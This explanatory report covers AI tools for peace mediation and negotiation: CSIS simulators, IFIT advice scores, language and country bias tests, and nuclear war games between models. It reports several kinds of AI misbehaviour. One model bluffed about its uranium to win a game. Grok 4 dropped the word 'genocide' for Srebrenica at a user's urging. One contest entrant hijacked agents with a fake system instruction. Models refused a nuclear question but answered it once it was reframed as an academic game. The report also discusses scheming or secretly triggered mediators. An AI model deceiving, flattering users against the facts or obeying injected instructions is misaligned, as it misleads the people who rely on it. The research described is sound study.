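In February 2025, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, put much the same two questions to a model for the benefit of the other side. CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* describes the steps:

1. They gave the software the full texts of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks between Russia and Ukraine.
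2. They asked the model what the agreements had in common.
3. They asked it to summarise the main issues in the articles.
4. They asked what could obstruct a deal.
5. They asked for three draft agreements, from the most limited to the most ambitious.

The technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The software finds relevant passages in a chosen set of documents and adds them to the model's prompt, which makes the answer less likely to contain fabricated information.

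The model correctly identified territory and security guarantees as the central issues, though these were obvious from news coverage. Some terms in its drafts were odd. The most limited draft required Russian forces to leave Ukraine but offered Ukraine no security guarantees or international monitoring. The most ambitious had Russia and Ukraine sign a mutual defence pact, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion. When the researchers asked for a version closer to Ukraine's interests, the model dropped the pact and wrote that Ukraine would remain nonaligned but could later join NATO. CSIS notes that it is unclear how Ukraine could do both.

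A current model would probably not make such a plain mistake, but the choice of documents is a more lasting problem. A collection of peace agreements leaves out talks that ended without one, so it can show what agreements usually say but not which terms persuade enemies to sign. CSIS also found that the model was vague about monitoring, verification and security guarantees. These clauses matter most if the main obstacle to peace is that neither side trusts the other to keep its word.

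CSIS recommends using AI to generate several versions of an agreement and anticipate Russian counteroffers, to find positions that serve American, Ukrainian and European interests. This also helps one side. If both delegations follow such advice, each will arrive with a well-argued draft that favours itself, and someone will still have to find terms that both can accept.

### The peace agreement simulator

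CSIS has also put a Ukraine-Russia peace agreement simulator on its website, where anyone can assemble a deal and see how Ukraine, Russia, the United States, and Europe (the EU and Britain together) might react. According to CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds*, the researchers started from peace plans for Ukraine published since January 2024, rather than from the 333 old agreements. With AI's help, they identified 20 negotiating items in those plans and sorted them into four categories: territory and sovereignty, security, economic conditions, and justice.

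The scores came from policy specialists and people close to the negotiations, whom CSIS asked to rate each item for each party from 0 to 10 on satisfaction and negotiability. Satisfaction is how well the item meets the party's core interests, and negotiability is how willing the party would be to compromise on it. Each party also has a minimum level of satisfaction, based on how it would fare without a deal. Below that level, it would probably abandon the talks. This minimum is an estimate of what earlier sections called a reservation value.

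Suppose a user chooses three provisions and the minimum for both Ukraine and Russia is 5. The scores here are invented, and the example assumes that the simulator simply averages them:

| Provision | Ukraine's satisfaction | Russia's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire on the current front line | 4 | 7 |
| European troops in Ukraine | 9 | 2 |
| Gradual end to sanctions | 4 | 9 |
| Average | 5.7 | 6.0 |

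Both parties' averages are above the minimum, so the deal looks possible. If the user removes the end to sanctions from the deal, Ukraine's average rises to 6.5, but Russia's falls to 4.5 and Russia walks out. The user can then press a button to highlight items that might bring a dissatisfied party back.

This is a good way to teach people that a deal is a package. It can also mislead them, because an average implies that Russia would accept European troops in exchange for enough sanctions relief, when it might refuse any deal that included those troops. The user might see this from a very low negotiability score, if the experts had judged Russia correctly.

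The experts CSIS surveyed may have misjudged the least each party would accept, because that is what a party has most reason to hide. CSIS used a statistical method, Bayesian item response theory, to allow for differences between the experts. This can correct for one expert who scores everything generously, but not for a mistake that all the experts share. A party's satisfaction on the day of signing also doesn't guarantee that a deal will last. CSIS says it wants to find durable settlements, but a party content with a ceasefire this year may be stronger in three years and want more.

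CSIS's account of the simulator doesn't include any check of its results against events. The simulator doesn't predict when the war will end, but researchers could test its assumption that a party below its minimum is likely to leave the talks. They could enter the terms of proposals that governments have publicly accepted or rejected and see whether the minimum predicted each answer. They would have to use scores that the experts gave before the government answered, because an expert who has just watched Russia reject a plan will naturally give it a low score for Russia.

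### What mediators want from AI

CSIS and the Doha Forum, an international policy conference in Qatar, consulted the other potential users in a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, describes the workshop. Mediation teams are often small and short of time, and they lack secure tools for analysis. The participants felt the most pressure from the number of parties in modern conflicts and from information scattered across many sources.

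Atalan and colleagues therefore consider it realistic for AI to combine and translate information, explore how different scenarios might develop, and help monitor an agreement after the parties sign it. None of these uses requires a government to accept a machine as its mediator. Like the workplace and divorce mediators in an earlier section, the participants mainly needed an assistant.

The participants worried about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. In the case of the artillery on the border, B might tell the mediator in private that it could pull back 45 km, and an assistant might paste the notes into a commercial chatbot to get a summary. B's limit would then be on a company's servers, perhaps in a country friendly to A. Even if nothing leaked, B might tell the mediator nothing more if it learned what had happened. Misrepresentation could be as harmful, because a summary that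 changes "we might consider" to "we accept" reports a concession B hasn't made.

Atalan and colleagues argue that AI should support work that the mediator controls, without replacing the mediator's judgment. They recommend training and written rules for mediators, partnerships to help charities and foreign ministries adopt secure tools, and a narrow trial of a scenario simulator. They also call for tests designed for mediation. A few organisations have begun to build such tests, and the early results are poor.

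### Three conflicts, six chatbots

The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), an international organisation that advises on negotiations and political transitions, ran the most direct test of AI's advice. In *AI on the Frontline*, Freeman and Bussemaker (2025) asked six AI models three questions based on real situations in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Two teams of five IFIT researchers independently scored the answers on ten dimensions of good practice, such as finding out about the context and warning of risks. Each dimension was worth up to 10 points, for a maximum of 100. A total of 50 meant "yes", the answer met the standard, and 100 meant "strong yes".

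The models averaged 27 out of 100. They did worst at asking questions, scoring 0.06 out of 10 for checking what the user wanted to achieve and 0.18 for checking the context, according to IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses* (2025). They did little better on risks, scoring 2.19, and often proposed dangerous actions without adequate warning. They also did poorly on the other seven dimensions, which must have averaged about 3.5.

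In August 2025, IFIT's researchers tried to fix the models' failure to ask questions. They repeated the Syria and Mexico questions with an added paragraph that told the models to follow basic practices of conflict resolution. The average score rose by 17.3 points. ChatGPT went from 24.8 to 59.7 and DeepSeek from 20.7 to 50.3, but the other four still failed. IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities* reports that reviewers saw the answers in random order, without the models' names.

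IFIT compared new scores on two questions with old scores on all three, so leaving out Sudan might explain some of the gain. It can't explain all of it, because even if ChatGPT had originally scored zero on Sudan, its average on the other two questions would have been 37.2, well below 59.7. A better reason for caution is that IFIT took the paragraph's instructions from its own scoring criteria. The experiment shows that models will do what a good mediator does if someone lists it for them. It doesn't show whether they would do it well, since a model earns points for asking a sensible question regardless of how well it uses the reply.

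A year later, IFIT put the original three questions to the same six brands of AI, without the paragraph. The results are in IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026):

| Model | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 |

The average rose to 37.1, but no model reached the pass mark. Gemini fell from first place to fifth, so the 2025 ranking was no longer a reliable guide to choosing an adviser. A year of progress added about ten points, less than the 17 that one paragraph of instructions had added. This suggests that much of the weakness comes from chatbots answering at once by default, rather than from limits on their ability. A foreign ministry can write its own instructions, but a village elder with a free app probably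 won't, and IFIT says that local peacemakers are increasingly turning to AI for advice.

IFIT announced scores only for AI models, so we can't tell from them how a human mediator would do on the same questions. Some professionals might also lose points for due diligence, given how many in the survey that Bergen and Kraus cited did no substantive preparation.

### When balance is the wrong answer

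A mediator also needs to know what happened in a conflict and which words will give offence. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested nine model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI on this. The 15 scenarios came from real conflicts, including those in Ukraine, Myanmar and South Sudan. Each had an original version and five variations, which made 90 conversations per model. An AI judge scored every conversation from 1 to 10 for insensitivity to the conflict, with 7 or more counting as a failure. Failures included treating genocide denial as a valid opinion and missing an ethnic slur.

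Of the nine models, GPT-5.4-mini did best, failing 6 per cent of the time, and Grok 4 did worst, failing 47 per cent of the time. In a variation where the user pressed for balance even though courts or strong evidence had already established who was responsible, five of the models failed at least 80 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2's failure rate rose from 20 to 87 per cent. In one conversation about the 1995 Srebrenica massacre, which international courts have ruled a genocide, the user said that Serbian partners found the word "genocide" prejudicial. Grok 4 removed it from the title and presented the legal finding as one interpretation among several.

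The overall failure rates come from 90 conversations per model, but the rates under pressure for balance come from only 15, so 87 per cent means 13 failures. All the conversations were in English. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which was also one of the models tested. Two peacebuilding practitioners helped to calibrate the scoring, and five runs of the judge agreed closely, which shows that it was consistent but not necessarily accurate. The failures under pressure are too frequent for chance to explain, though a different judge might have ranked the models differently.

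The result matters for mediation because mediators often look for even-handed language, and common-ground software is designed to find it. If participants vote on a sentence that one side denies, it will score badly even if it is true, and a vaguer one will replace it. Sometimes a mediator accepts this deliberately and leaves a word out of a joint text so that talks can continue. But the user in the Srebrenica conversation wanted a summary that readers would rely on for the facts. A model that can't distinguish these two tasks could mislead a mediator about the history and then help write a text that survivors find unforgivable.

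The models did worst on Israel and the Palestinians and on Russia and Ukraine, despite heavy news coverage of both conflicts, and comparatively well on Rwanda and its neighbours. Kryshtal suggests that models learn about older conflicts from scholars and tribunals, and about current ones from partisan arguments in the news. If so, AI will be least reliable on current wars, which are the ones mediators are trying to end.

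### The same question in 112 languages

Two delegations may get different answers from the same model because they ask in different languages, as the older research on casualty figures in Hebrew and Arabic suggested. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested newer models on the war in Ukraine.

Chupilkin wrote ten pairs of statements. In one pair, the first statement held that a fair peace would require Ukraine to accept Russian sovereignty over Crimea, and the second that it would require Russia to accept Ukrainian sovereignty. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, which produced 67,200 ratings. The measure of each language's leaning was:

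Balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements

Chupilkin compared how AI models scored pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian statements in different languages. The balance is the average pro-Russian score minus the average pro-Ukrainian score, both out of 100, so a negative number favours Ukraine. The models favoured Ukraine in every language, but the balance ranged from −70.5 in Ukrainian to −27.3 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. In Russian, it was −45.0. Countries whose languages produced answers more favourable to Russia also tended to have publics that liked Russia more (a correlation of 0.57) and to give Ukraine less aid.

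Part of the spread may come from problems with language. Chupilkin relied on automatic translation and automatic checks, and a model that performs poorly in a language may rate opposite statements more alike, which moves the balance towards zero. This might explain some of the result for Sango, but it is less likely to explain the result for Russian, in which models perform well.

The 25-point gap between Russian and Ukrainian matters most to negotiators. Each delegation could ask in its own language what a fair settlement would be, get an answer somewhat closer to its government's view than the other delegation's answer, and take this as neutral confirmation. A mediator can guard against this by asking in both languages and comparing the replies. But Chupilkin measured only whether models agree with set statements, not whether they would recommend different terms in different languages or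 change anyone's opinion.

### What nobody has measured

Pozniak and Sania found very few tests of AI in foreign policy. They screened the records of 79,954 research papers from 2018 to April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and identified 12 as directly relevant. Seven tested AI on strategy games such as Diplomacy. The other five dealt with real foreign policy questions, such as how models describe territorial disputes and whether they escalate simulated crises.

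The true number could be considerably higher. Pozniak and Sania checked 500 of the papers that their search had rejected and found none that were relevant. But even if those 500 were a random sample, the result would be consistent with up to 0.6 per cent of the rejected papers, or about 470, being relevant. Governments may also have secret tests. Still, the gaps that Pozniak and Sania describe are real. Researchers simplify negotiations until they can score them by price or by whether the parties agree. They have no shared set of real cases, because governments keep the records secret. They seldom measure whether an AI system helps people build trust or whether the terms last, and their studies define success too differently to be compared.

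The tests in this section fit that description:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| IFIT's three conflict questions | Whether advice follows accepted professional practice |
| Kryshtal's conversations | Whether answers distort a conflict or adopt hostile language |
| Chupilkin's statements | Whether a model's stated opinions depend on the language |
| The CSIS simulator | What experts think each party would accept |

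No one negotiated in any of these tests. Following good practice and getting the history right should help, and a model that does neither is a poor adviser. But a model could score 90 on IFIT's scale and still recommend terms that the other side would never sign, and a blunt model that scored 30 could suggest the trade that makes a deal possible.

To find out whether the advice leads to better agreements, researchers would have to give it to some negotiators and not to others. If half of all talks succeed without AI and 60 per cent succeed with it, a trial would need nearly 400 negotiations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. There are far too few wars for that. A trial would be feasible with land disputes, labour disputes, or diplomats in training exercises, but success there might not carry over to talks between armed enemies.

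Pozniak and Sania recommend breaking a diplomat's work into smaller tasks and testing AI on each one. The tasks might include mapping the parties to a conflict and their constraints, spotting an ambiguous clause in a draft, or tracking who is keeping an agreement. They would compare people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI. Some critics object that any such score turns a political judgment into a technical one, and Pozniak and Sania accept this for diplomacy as a whole. The objection is weaker for a narrow task, such as checking a draft treaty for clauses that contradict each other, as two seemed to in the CSIS model's version for Ukraine. That check doesn't require a political judgment, and a ministry could test a model on it now with treaties from its own archive.

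## How could AI mediation and negotiation tools make conflict worse?

Even good advice can do harm when only one side has it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, people with weaker agents in Anthropic's trial market got worse prices without noticing, but each had a budget of only $100, so nobody could lose much. An armed state that gets the worse offer may fight instead of accepting it.

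### Advice that makes a government bolder

In the earlier crisis, state A can demand either 0.7 or 0.9 of the territory. B always accepts the demand for 0.7. If A demands 0.9, a reluctant B accepts but a resolute B fights, and A can then expect only 0.5.

Suppose A gets an AI adviser that predicts whether B will back down. It correctly predicts this for 80 per cent of reluctant opponents, but also wrongly predicts it for 30 per cent of resolute ones. A demands 0.9 when the adviser expects B to back down, and 0.7 otherwise. The effect on peace depends on what A would have done without the adviser:

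| | B is resolute in 60 of 100 crises | B is resolute in 40 of 100 crises |
|---|---|---|
| Wars without the adviser | 0 | 40 |
| Wars with the adviser | 18 | 12 |

In the left column, A would have demanded a safe 0.7 every time without the adviser. The adviser makes A bolder, and 18 of the 60 resolute opponents fight. In the right column, A would have demanded 0.9 every time, and the adviser makes it more careful. A's average result improves in both cases, from 0.70 to about 0.73 in the left column and from 0.74 to about 0.77 in the right, so A has reason to use the software even where it makes war more likely.

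Dafoe and colleagues expected gains in coercive skill to cancel out when both sides have them. But in this example, giving B the same software would not help, because B already knows whether it is resolute. B needs a way to prove its resolve, which a trusted mediator with independent evidence could provide.

### Deals against everyone else

A mediator helps the parties to a negotiation, who may be plotting against people outside it. Forethought warns that its proposed coordination tools could help AI companies collude, criminals organise and small groups plan coups. It is especially worried about tools that keep information secret.

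A confidential matching service could make a coup less risky to organise. Suppose a general has to sound out nine colleagues, and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the conversation. The chance that none of them does is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent, so the plot will probably come to light early. The service would remove much of that risk if it revealed the officers' names to one another only once enough of them had signed up. Dissidents under a dictatorship and officers who wanted to resist a coup could use the same service.

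To limit misuse, Forethought proposes building only "defence-favoured" versions of these tools, choosing designs and projects with that risk in mind. It sees little potential for misuse in group facilitation that happens in the open. It also favours software that finds loopholes in an institution's rules, provided everyone can get it, because defenders could then close the loopholes before anyone exploits them. It argues that somebody will build coordination tools anyway, probably with less care, and that the same tools would help the rest of society organise against plotters.

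Forethought says it isn't sure which designs qualify and has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else. The designs that look safest are also hard to use for peacemaking, because they are open and hostile governments usually need secrecy to negotiate at all.

One reader of Forethought's designs objected that honest AI representatives might lose to dishonest people. A person negotiating without the software could exaggerate, sign a deal and then break it, while the software couldn't lie or defect. People might then refuse to use such representatives, or corrupt them. One of the designers replied that an honest representative could still withhold information, and could earn a reputation for honesty that few individuals have the chance to build. Reputation works best for people who make many deals, though, and a government negotiating the end of a war may care much more about that deal than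 about the next one.

### A mediator that serves someone else

Both sides tell a mediator things that they hide from each other, so a corrupt mediator is more dangerous than a biased adviser. It can favour one side without leaking anything. If states A and B would both accept any split that gives A between 50 and 70 per cent of the territory, a mediator loyal to A can propose 66 per cent, and both will sign.

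Bias is hard to detect from a mediator's record. Suppose an honest mediator's proposals typically vary by five percentage points around the fair split, and a corrupt mediator's proposals vary as much but favour one side by two points on average. An auditor would need about 50 comparable disputes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bias. Giving the mediator the same dispute twice, with the countries' names swapped, would be quicker.

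Researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI have done much the same with AI advisers. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 scenarios and varied the countries involved. All seven treated some countries differently, and they often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models on nuclear policy. On average, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of their answers when advising North Korea, and in 10 per cent when advising the United States, the lowest rate for any country.

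The United States got relatively forceful advice in the 2025 test and the most restrained advice in the 2026 test. The models and questions had both changed, so a government can't assume that a slant found in one test will appear in another. Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences in nuclear advice bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some differences may be appropriate. A name-swapping test would also miss a model trained to favour one side only when given a secret trigger.

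A government might be able to influence an AI mediator without having access to it. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, cite research in *Nature* by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who found that state-controlled media shape the text that models learn from. Models questioned in the language of a country with tight press control gave answers friendlier to its government. The research did not test advice on strategy, but a mediator has to describe a conflict before it can propose terms, and the same bias could affect that description.

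Slanted text is more dangerous if it changes readers' minds. The Habermas Machine's statements shifted opinion only modestly, but its developers were not testing deliberate propaganda, so a mediator designed to persuade might have more effect.

Outsiders could also hijack an honest mediator. One entrant in the MIT negotiation contest hijacked opposing agents with a fake system instruction. Another reader of Forethought's designs worried that if AI systems negotiate, arbitrate and monitor agreements, a model with goals its developers never intended would have influence over all three tasks. The designer replied that manipulation by people is the more urgent problem, because many of these tools could run on models not much stronger than those already available, while effective scheming would require a much more capable model. The designer added that older models could repeat the work of newer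 ones, and people could investigate any disagreement. The argument about urgency gets weaker as models improve, unless mediators keep running on the old ones.

A third reader asked how an AI monitor could avoid certifying lies now that fake evidence is easy to produce. The designer called this the hardest technical problem in the set and suggested letting the monitor investigate for itself, perhaps with cameras and robots, because a whole world is harder to fake than a document. Such an investigation could show whether artillery has moved, but it would help less in deciding whether the move broke an agreement that the two sides interpret differently.

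### Agreement that hides a dispute

Suppose A and B sign a smoothly written promise to pull their artillery back "a safe distance" from the border. A has 10 km in mind, and B has 40 km. When A pulls back 10 km, B thinks A has broken the promise and trusts A less than if they had never signed. Carter and Begin left Camp David with a similar misunderstanding about settlements.

Vague wording can keep talks going if both sides know what they have left unsettled. AI adds the risk that a draft will read so smoothly that the people who sign it don't notice they still disagree.

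A mediator could look for hidden disputes by asking each side separately what the text requires in particular cases, such as whether moving the guns back 15 km would comply, or leaving them in place without ammunition. A language model could write hundreds of such questions, and the text would need clarifying wherever the two sides' answers differed.

People who never took part are harder to protect. CMI's dialogue for Sudanese women reached mostly people abroad and nobody under 25. If negotiators treated the result as what Sudanese women think, young women inside Sudan would have to argue against a consensus reached without them. Organisers can publish who took part and how each group voted, but they can't report the views of people they didn't reach.

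### AI models in simulated crises

AI advisers might also recommend escalation. Kenneth Payne of King's College London told Axios that AI already advises human strategists, though "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Much of the evidence of escalation comes from games between AI models. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), agents running on five models played the leaders of eight nations. All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated later.

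Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game. In each period, every agent either attacked or did nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Four models played each version 20 times:

| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents, no messages | 81.3% |
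| Two agents who know there are ten periods | 100% |

The effect of messages looks encouraging for mediation, but the whole difference between the two versions arose before any agent had read a message. Agents could not read a message until the period after the other agent sent it, and 33 of the 34 attacks in the version with messages came in the first period. The prospect of talking may have made the agents more patient, but the result can't show that anything they said prevented an attack.

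The payoffs explain much of the aggression. Chupilkin told agents that the outcomes, from best to worst, were attacking while the other did nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. In a single period, attacking is better whatever the other agent does. If agents know that the tenth period is the last, they should attack in it, which leaves no reason to hold back in the ninth, and so on back to the first. A model that attacked was following standard game theory, but the game treats a surprise attack as the best outcome, when it may be the worst between two nuclear powers that can both retaliate.

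### Points for winning

In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 models play 54 matches of a strategy game in which each side tries to destroy the other's base. The models accepted only one of 14 peace proposals and three of 46 ceasefires. But a win was worth 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss nothing, so a model should accept peace only if its chance of winning is below one in three. Two evenly matched models could each expect 1.5 points from fighting on, so both should refuse. The players' combined score was 3 points if one destroyed the other and only 2 if they made peace, whereas a real war leaves the two sides with less to share than peace would.

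The ceasefires weren't very attractive either, because accepting one could give the enemy time to finish a bomb. They banned ordinary attacks for three turns but still allowed a nuclear launch, though it took more uranium during a ceasefire.

The only peace deal depended on a threat. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had the 25 units of uranium needed to launch, when it had only 24. GLM 5.2 had 11 and accepted the draw. Ricci had not told any model to bluff. Models mentioned nuclear matters in only 14 per cent of the turns in which they built a missile silo, though they may sometimes simply have left the subject out.

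Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, simulated 21 nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and privately chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Models fired tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. After a nuclear threat or strike by one side, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

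GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game without a deadline, but it escalated sharply and won 75 per cent of games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Even so, a test of an AI adviser in calm conditions may be a poor guide to what it will recommend an hour before an ultimatum expires.

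Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession therefore lost territory unless the opponent conceded at least as much. The rules gave no reward for a settlement that suited both sides, so a mediator would have had almost nothing to offer.

League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, saw a different result when they let two nuclear-armed AI players in a border dispute set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The analysts ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two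 ways, so they can't say which difference mattered.

### Advice without a score

In Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark, models chose from fixed answers to separate questions, and there was no winner. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

The gap between 2 per cent here and 95 per cent in Payne's games is smaller than it looks, because each game contains many decisions. Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns, or about 31 choices between the two players. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of resulting in nuclear use, almost half of the games would include nuclear use.

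The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once would not know that the same model might answer differently if asked again.

Limiting models to fixed answer choices can also make them look less cooperative than they are. GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to cooperate on arms control about 70 per cent of the time, but their only choices were to cooperate or not. In a small follow-up across all eight models, the researchers added "None of the above". Models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions, which is how real arms control usually begins.

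### What the games can show about leaders

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between models provide data about models but very little about human leaders. They suspect that models escalate because of the text they are trained on. Public writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and shows of resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter others. Officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data.

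League and Dawson's explanation, that the game's goal causes the escalation, is easier to test. They propose running one scenario on one model a few hundred times, with and without a set goal, and with moves chosen freely or from a fixed list.

People may behave differently from models in the same crisis. Payne cites an earlier war game in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. The nuclear benchmark has no human answers, so we can't tell whether experts would recommend threats more or less often than the models.

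The danger also depends on what leaders do with the advice. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, is more concerned about the people using decision aids, who may become complacent. A president might ignore a reckless recommendation, or accept it because only ten minutes remain and it is worded confidently. To find out how leaders would respond, researchers would have to put people through the same simulated crisis with and without AI advice.

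### Safeguards that researchers have tested

Simple changes to a model's settings or instructions may reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports promising first results from two such changes, neither of which needs much expertise, in a simulated 14-day war game. The researchers chose a small model without safety training because they expected it to escalate often, so the results may not apply to stronger models. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their other aims, so a model that always recommended doing nothing could score well even if its advice would be useless to a government under attack.

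Training with human feedback may help too. In the 2024 war game, the most escalatory of the five models was the only one trained without it, according to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*. A single model is weak evidence, and GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines suggests that trained restraint can fail under pressure.

Developers can't rely on a model's refusals if users can simply reword the question. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch nuclear weapons, but all nine models in the study engaged once the researchers described the same decision as a move in an academic game. Only one side in that game had nuclear weapons and the other could not retaliate, so the results are weak evidence about deterrence between nuclear powers.

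Asking a model the same question several times can expose some bad advice. In Jensen and colleagues' test, 78 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's recommendations of a nuclear option came on questions where it also gave non-nuclear answers, so a staff officer who asked five times would often see the disagreement. But a consistent answer isn't necessarily a safe one. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

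These tests all concern advisers. The main protections for mediators are still proposals, including designs that favour defence, checks by older models, and tests that swap the parties' names. Researchers could try them in mock negotiations by paying one team to corrupt the mediator and another to detect the corruption before anyone signs an agreement.
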